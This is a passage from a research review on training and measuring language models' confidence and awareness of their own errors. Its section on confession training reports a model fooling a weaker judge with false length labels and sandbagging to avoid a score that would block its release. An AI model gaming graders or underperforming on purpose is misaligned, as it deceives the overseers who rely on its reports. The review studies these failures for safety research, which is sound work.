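Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward or with the combined one. One pair learned from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and another from mathematics problems. The last three columns give averages over five or six other sets of questions:

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC2 elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
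|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, combined | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, combined | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accuracy stayed about the same on the training tasks, while calibration and discrimination improved. The gains partly transferred to unfamiliar questions, where the combined reward roughly halved the calibration error, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error often remained high.

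The copies trained with right-or-wrong rewards were a weak baseline for stated confidence because, judging by their scores, they reported nearly full confidence every time. Their token probabilities were sometimes more informative. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC2 of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the confidence stated by the copy trained with the combined reward. The combined reward may have taught the model to report information that its probabilities already contained there, but this cannot explain the gain in mathematics, where the answer's probability scored only 0.52.

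The mathematics model also did not use all the information available to it. A separate classifier, trained to judge the other copy's solutions, reached 0.78. A short round of supervised training on examples of reasoning about uncertainty raised the model's own score to 0.78, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, below the untrained base model's 47.8%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that a combined reward for correctness and calibration made the model noticeably less accurate on 2024 AIME problems than a right-or-wrong reward did. They therefore rewarded the tokens of the solution only for correctness and those of the confidence statement only for calibration. They based the confidence target partly on the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem, which is less noisy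 than the result of one attempt. This method matched the accuracy of right-or-wrong training over five sets of problems and reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

Ma and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with a proof that, in an overconfident model, a training step that raises accuracy worsens calibration. The proof assumes that the model is more confident in its right solutions, so making them more likely raises its average confidence further. But it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although the same step also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap between the two. The experimental result is better evidence than the proof, and it is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which identifies the replies that earn the highest reward but does not show whether training will find them.

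The simplest way to protect accuracy is to train a model's confidence ratings without training its answers. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions, then treated each answer as fixed and trained only the confidence rating that followed. Their reward was another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the actual outcome. Under this rule the penalty for a fully confident error would be infinite, so they capped it. The model could not increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes, because the reward did not influence its answers.

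After training, accuracy stayed at 63%, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC2 rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The rate of agreement among repeated attempts gave an AUROC2 of 0.82 without any training, and a probe on the model's hidden states also scored 0.82. Most of the AUROC2 gain could therefore have come from learning to report consistency, though the trained model scored slightly higher than consistency alone.

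As in the experiment by Yax and colleagues, much of the benefit was limited to topics close to those used in training. After training on trivia, the model's AUROC2 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions, it rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration error did not improve.

### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

Park and colleagues also used their paired questions, a trivia question and a separate yes-or-no question about knowing the answer, to train open models. The reward is:

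reward = (1 if the answer is right) + (1 if the yes or no matches the result)

If the chance of being right is p, saying yes earns 2p on average and saying no earns 1, so the model should say yes when p is above one half. After a no, a right answer and a wrong one earn the same total, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose or by trying to answer correctly.

Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary reinforcement learning. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that had scored well. They then repeated the process from the new model. These are the results on TriviaQA:

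| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Type 2 d' before | Type 2 d' after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 41.9% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 51.2% | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 55.6% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.7% | 55.6% | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Discrimination improved in every model. Accuracy rose in four of them and fell by one point in the smallest. Higher accuracy cannot fully explain the improvement, because the smallest model's d' still rose from 0.20 to 0.93. AUROC2, calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", also rose to about 0.75 in all three Qwen models. The 3B model started at 0.60.

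The training had some effect on a question format it did not include. Park and colleagues let the Qwen models reply "I don't know" to the trivia questions themselves, and counted how often a model answered questions it could get right or declined ones it could not. For the 3B model, this share rose from 60% to 78%. But the trained 3B model got only 41% of the questions right when it could decline, compared with 51% when it had to answer, so it was also declining questions it could have answered correctly.

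*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found less transfer between formats. It compared two tasks: rating one's confidence in a single answer, and choosing which of two questions one is more likely to get right. Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination, but training on one task did not reliably help with the other. Training on both produced broader gains. A model that had learned to use a general signal of error would probably use it in both tasks.

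A model could also do well on Park and colleagues' test by recognising which trivia questions are obscure. To rule this out, they taught the 1.5B model invented facts and then gave it the usual training on real trivia. When they asked whether it knew the answers to questions about the invented facts, its d' was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without the trivia training. They concluded that the model based these judgements on its own knowledge, since it could not have learned the facts in pretraining.

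The published figures undermine this conclusion. The trained model got 51.09% of these questions right, so replying no to every one would have matched its results on 48.91% of them. The reported agreement is 48.97%, down from 53.92% before the trivia training. A model with a positive d' can only score this low if it replies no almost every time, so the d' of 0.65 must depend on a very small share of yes replies. The model discriminates better on ordinary trivia, but this experiment hardly tests whether it does so by checking its own knowledge.

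### Training confidence to match consistency

Most of these methods reward confidence that predicts correctness. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly rewarded confidence that matches the model's consistency across responses. They estimated the model's confidence in each statement from how well the statement agreed with other sampled responses, and rewarded the model for reporting a confidence close to that estimate. Smaller parts of the reward covered correctness and calibration.

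They also added a second layer of self-assessment. After a response, the model predicts what share of its confidence ratings are faithful in this sense, meaning close to its measured consistency. The training then calculates:

self-assessment score = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the ratings in a response are more faithful than average for that question, the algorithm multiplies this part of the learning signal by 1 plus the self-assessment score. Among good responses, it therefore favours those whose quality the model judged correctly.

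The models trained on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and then faced ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. These are the averages, where faithfulness runs from 0 to 1:

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% |
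| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% |

Self-assessment improved transfer most in Qwen. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same main target raised faithfulness to 0.75 on the kind of question used in training, but the average over all ten sets fell below the untrained model's. With self-assessment, faithfulness was 0.85 on the kind of question used in training and averaged 0.83 over all ten sets. In Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning transferred well without self-assessment.

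These gains are in faithfulness, whereas the other studies measure calibration or discrimination. Liu and colleagues also report the squared error between a model's consistency and its correctness. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, self-assessment lowered this error from 0.26 to 0.19 in Qwen but raised it from 0.20 to 0.26 in Llama. A model can therefore become better at reporting how consistent its answers are while that consistency becomes a worse guide to whether they are right.

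Faithful confidence also has the blind spot that Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar topics. A model that gives the same wrong answer 97% of the time should, by this standard, report about 97% confidence in it. Researchers could test whether a training method does better by comparing a model's confidence in right and wrong answers that it gives equally consistently. A model that had learned only to report its consistency would have an AUROC2 of 0.5 on that comparison, however well it scored on the full set of questions.

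## How far to rely on what models say about their errors

The three main uses of a model's reports about its own errors are choosing which answers to check, withholding doubtful answers, and accepting confident answers without checking them. Each use needs stronger evidence than the one before. Choosing answers to check requires only that confidence tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Withholding answers also requires a suitable threshold, because every right answer withheld is a loss. Accepting answers unchecked is safe only if the model makes very few confident errors.

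### Choosing which answers to check

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A makes 200 errors and flags 80 of them as doubtful, along with 40 right answers. If a person checks the flagged answers and corrects the wrong ones, 120 errors remain. Model B makes 50 errors and flags none. B is still safer, since without any checking it leaves fewer than half as many errors as A does after checking.

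A's flags are informative, because two-thirds of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with a fifth of all its answers. But about 14% of the 880 answers it did not flag are wrong, nearly three times B's error rate.

Error awareness matters more when models are similarly accurate. Suppose Model C makes 60 errors and, like A, flags 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Checking the 71 flagged answers leaves 36 errors, whereas checking 71 of B's answers at random would leave about 46. C is therefore safer than B when people check that many answers, although it makes more errors.

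When checking takes little effort, it can also make sense to choose the model that is better at recognising its errors. If A flagged 400 answers, including 180 of its errors, checking them all would leave 20 errors. Checking 400 of B's answers at random would leave about 30.

People may check a model's answers less when the model is more accurate. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes. B's users might stop checking altogether, and nothing in its answers would alert them to the 50 errors.

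### The cost of withholding answers

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.71. The model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC2 of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and this share fell below 5% only when AUROC2 was 0.95 or above. In the studies they reviewed, confidence measures for realistic factual questions mostly had an AUROC2 between 0.70 and 0.85.

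The 5% error rate is probably a share of all questions, since a model with an AUROC2 of 0.71 could hardly get errors down to 5% of the answers it gives by withholding only that many right ones. On this reading, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions and declines the other 59. About one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate their right and wrong answers well enough to avoid the trade-off between making errors and withholding right answers. Newer results suggest that models can withhold fewer right answers than in Yona and colleagues' simulation. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon made about 5 errors per 100 questions and may have withheld only about a sixth of its right answers.

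A model can also give an answer and say that it is uncertain. If 60% of a group of answers are right, hedging keeps the right ones, which would be lost if the model withheld the whole group. Yona and colleagues want the wording to reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, which is close to the consistency that Liu and colleagues trained models to report. Yona and colleagues call wrong answers that a model gives consistently "honest mistakes", and accept that only more knowledge can remove them.

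Models often fail to apply a stated threshold themselves, so software may have to decide for them, as it did in MIRROR's agent tests.

### Accepting answers without checking

To certify answers as safe, a developer has to know how often the model is wrong when it is most confident. If 1% of such answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A developer therefore needs to find no errors in about 300 checked answers to support a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, and in about 3,000 to support a claim that fewer than 0.1% are.

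Such a result applies only to similar questions. A model's confidence is often less informative on unfamiliar topics, even after training. Current self-reports can also fall far short of this standard, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in Dai and Wang's tests.

### Why a self-assessment should prompt a check

A system that reviews its own work may reach a conclusion and then judge it unjustified. One possible rule, which Agolli calls the veto, is to withdraw every such conclusion. Agolli argues that the judgment should lead to a check instead, because the process that keeps or drops conclusions may use information that the self-assessment lacks.

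In Agolli's example, a generally reliable evaluator warns an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, of which only 100 rest on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. Dropping everything therefore scores 0, and keeping everything scores −800.

The agent also has an internal signal, which is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment cannot use this signal, but relies on a separate cue, such as a fallible check of the reasoning, and approves a conclusion only when the cue is present:

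| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, so the agent keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present, so the agent keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent, so the agent drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent, so the agent drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is correct for 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those rejections are wrong. The veto therefore lowers the score from 50 to 37.

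The rejections are still informative. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are unsound, compared with one of the 39 approved ones. Suppose the agent can check a conclusion before reporting it, each check deducts 0.2 points, and the check always reveals whether the reasoning is sound. Reporting the 101 rejected conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the approved ones would lower their score from 37 to 30.2.

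Agolli acknowledges that the example depends on its assumptions, including equal weights for gains and losses. If an unsound conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good, withdrawing the 101 disputed conclusions is better than keeping them unchecked. An invented court case could easily do that much harm. The argument for checking depends less on these weights, because a perfect check removes the unsound conclusions however harmful they are.

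Agolli also cautions that no study has shown a current model to be in this state. The experiments on probes and confidence concern whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. They also do not show that, after a credible warning, a model keeps using a signal of soundness that is unavailable to its self-assessment.

The example proves that high overall reliability is not enough to justify a veto. Developers need to test a self-assessment on the cases where it would overrule the model. Rewarding a model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree does not avoid the problem, because the model could learn to approve every conclusion it keeps. Developers would then lose the disagreements that showed which conclusions were worth checking.

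### How people read a model's confidence

Informative confidence does not help people if the wording of an answer doesn't convey it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia. Confidence based on token probabilities had an AUROC2 of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's ratings had an AUROC2 of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

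The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Statements such as "I am not sure" lowered people's trust, as they should. But longer explanations raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

To estimate the benefit of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. These ratings were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model is unsure is therefore of limited use to someone who has no better source.

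These models are old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently. But people also overlook signs of error in other automated systems. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes Open Data Institute research that found people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, partly because they miss such signs and partly because they trust the system over their own judgement.

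### Chatbots on medicine and the news

Doctors and patients may act on a wrong answer before anyone discovers the mistake. In 2025, Griot and colleagues tested 12 models on medical exam questions and found that the models gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing. Yona and colleagues cite another medical study, in which the best confidence measure for GPT-4 had an AUROC2 of 0.79. A measure with that score can help people decide which answers to check, but it is far too unreliable to certify that any answer is correct.

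BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes a study in which half of the answers that five chatbots gave to health questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. This finding does not establish whether the chatbots could have identified the problematic answers.

For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and whether its answers stayed consistent. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

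In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was going to fact-check, and found 39 major errors in five months. In one error, ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage from Tel Aviv, and gave a news outlet, a date and a street name. As with *Varghese*, the details made a false answer look as if someone had checked it.

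Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. The companies also disputed how well the trial represented ordinary use. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer service rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them.

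### Training models to confess

The training described so far mostly taught models to predict whether an answer was right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own misconduct, such as breaking an instruction or exploiting a flaw in a test. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and receives a reward for the answer.
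2. A further instruction asks it for a confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.
4. Training applies this reward only to the confession, so admitting a fault costs the model nothing.

OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

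In another experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model judged the results. The model learned to fool this judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can cheat on a task and then admit it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of a reward and cheating has a 50% chance. The model then does better by cheating. But if a lie in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, and the judge accepts an honest admission more often than that, the model does better by confessing honestly. A model that has cheated can often point to the evidence, which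 is easier than inventing a convincing cover story.

This argument works best for faults the model can identify. When a model reports no fault, its report can be as hard to verify as the answer itself. OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. Confession training is therefore weakest on unnoticed errors, which matter most for error awareness.

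Yona and colleagues go further and say that the ability to confess does not transfer from deliberate violations to hallucinations. OpenAI says its tests covered both hallucinations and deliberate misconduct, and that the model was very likely to confess to the behaviours the tests provoked. OpenAI's 4.4% figure is an average over all of these tests, so it does not settle the disagreement.

In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model more often admitted that its bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a high score that would have prevented its release.

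They also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. Confessions were often less useful than the reasoning, though some of the tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions were not designed to report. Written reasoning may also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which confessions can miss. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

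### Errors that each method misses

People do not have to rely on a model's own account, but every alternative has its own blind spots:

| Method | Evidence it uses | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the model says about its answer | Confident errors, and doubts that do not reach the report |
| Repeated sampling | Several answers from the same model | Wrong answers the model gives every time |
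| Probe | The model's hidden states | Errors on topics unlike its training data, and many consistent errors |
| Second model | Another model's answer or judgement | Errors that both models make |
| Outside verification | Documents, tests or experts | Errors in the sources, and claims that no source covers |

Self-report and repeated sampling are most likely to miss confident errors, because the model tends to endorse them when asked and repeat them when resampled. Repeated sampling is still useful for other errors. Yona and colleagues cite a method that groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. It had an average AUROC2 of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

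Orgad and colleagues found that probes are also weaker on consistent errors. Probes need access to hidden states, which most users of commercial models do not have.

A second model can catch a confident error by the first if it does not make the same error. In Full Fact's trial, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled the same fake picture of a damaged aircraft window as real, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the mistake. Checking a model's answer with another copy of the same model is even riskier. Agolli cites studies in which models acting as judges favoured their own outputs, including wrong ones.

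Outside verification is the best defence against confident errors because it does not depend on the model's own judgement. A court clerk could say that *Varghese* was not authentic however confident ChatGPT had been. After Full Fact published its corrections, some chatbots used them to give the right answer, but others repeated the error. One Gemini model supported false claims about King Charles with links to fake news articles, so a search verifies an answer only if its sources are sound. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a curated database of evidence as the most promising approach to automated fact-checking, but says the database must cover many topics, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence.

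Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so a system may search for evidence only when the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues regard this as a main use of self-assessment in agents, since it avoids needless searches. But such a system won't search when the model is confident and wrong. People can also check a random sample of the confident answers to catch some of these errors and estimate how many remain. In the Model A example, checking 100 of the 880 unflagged answers at random would find about 14 errors.

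### What an evaluation should publish beside accuracy

Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers a model loses as it withholds more answers to reduce its error rate. This curve shows whether a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate. A single hallucination rate doesn't show this, because developers can lower it just by having a model decline more often. The researchers also recommend testing whether the method makes the model less helpful at other tasks, such as programming.

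The curve should come with enough information for others to judge and reproduce it:

- The number of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers, and how many right and wrong answers the model flagged.
- Calibration and discrimination as separate scores, with margins of error and results for each subject and level of difficulty.
- The error rate among the most confident answers, with the number of answers behind it. This matters most to anyone who wants to accept answers unchecked.
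- Results for the same questions with distractors, and for topics that played no part in training or calibration.
- A comparison with output consistency and with another model's confidence, to establish whether the self-report adds any information.
- The exact prompts, confidence scale, penalties and grading rules, with a human review of the supposed confident errors.

Where privacy and test security allow, evaluators should also release each answer with its grade and confidence. Other researchers could then recalculate the scores when a measure turns out to be unsuitable, as Cacioli had to do with meta-d'/d'.
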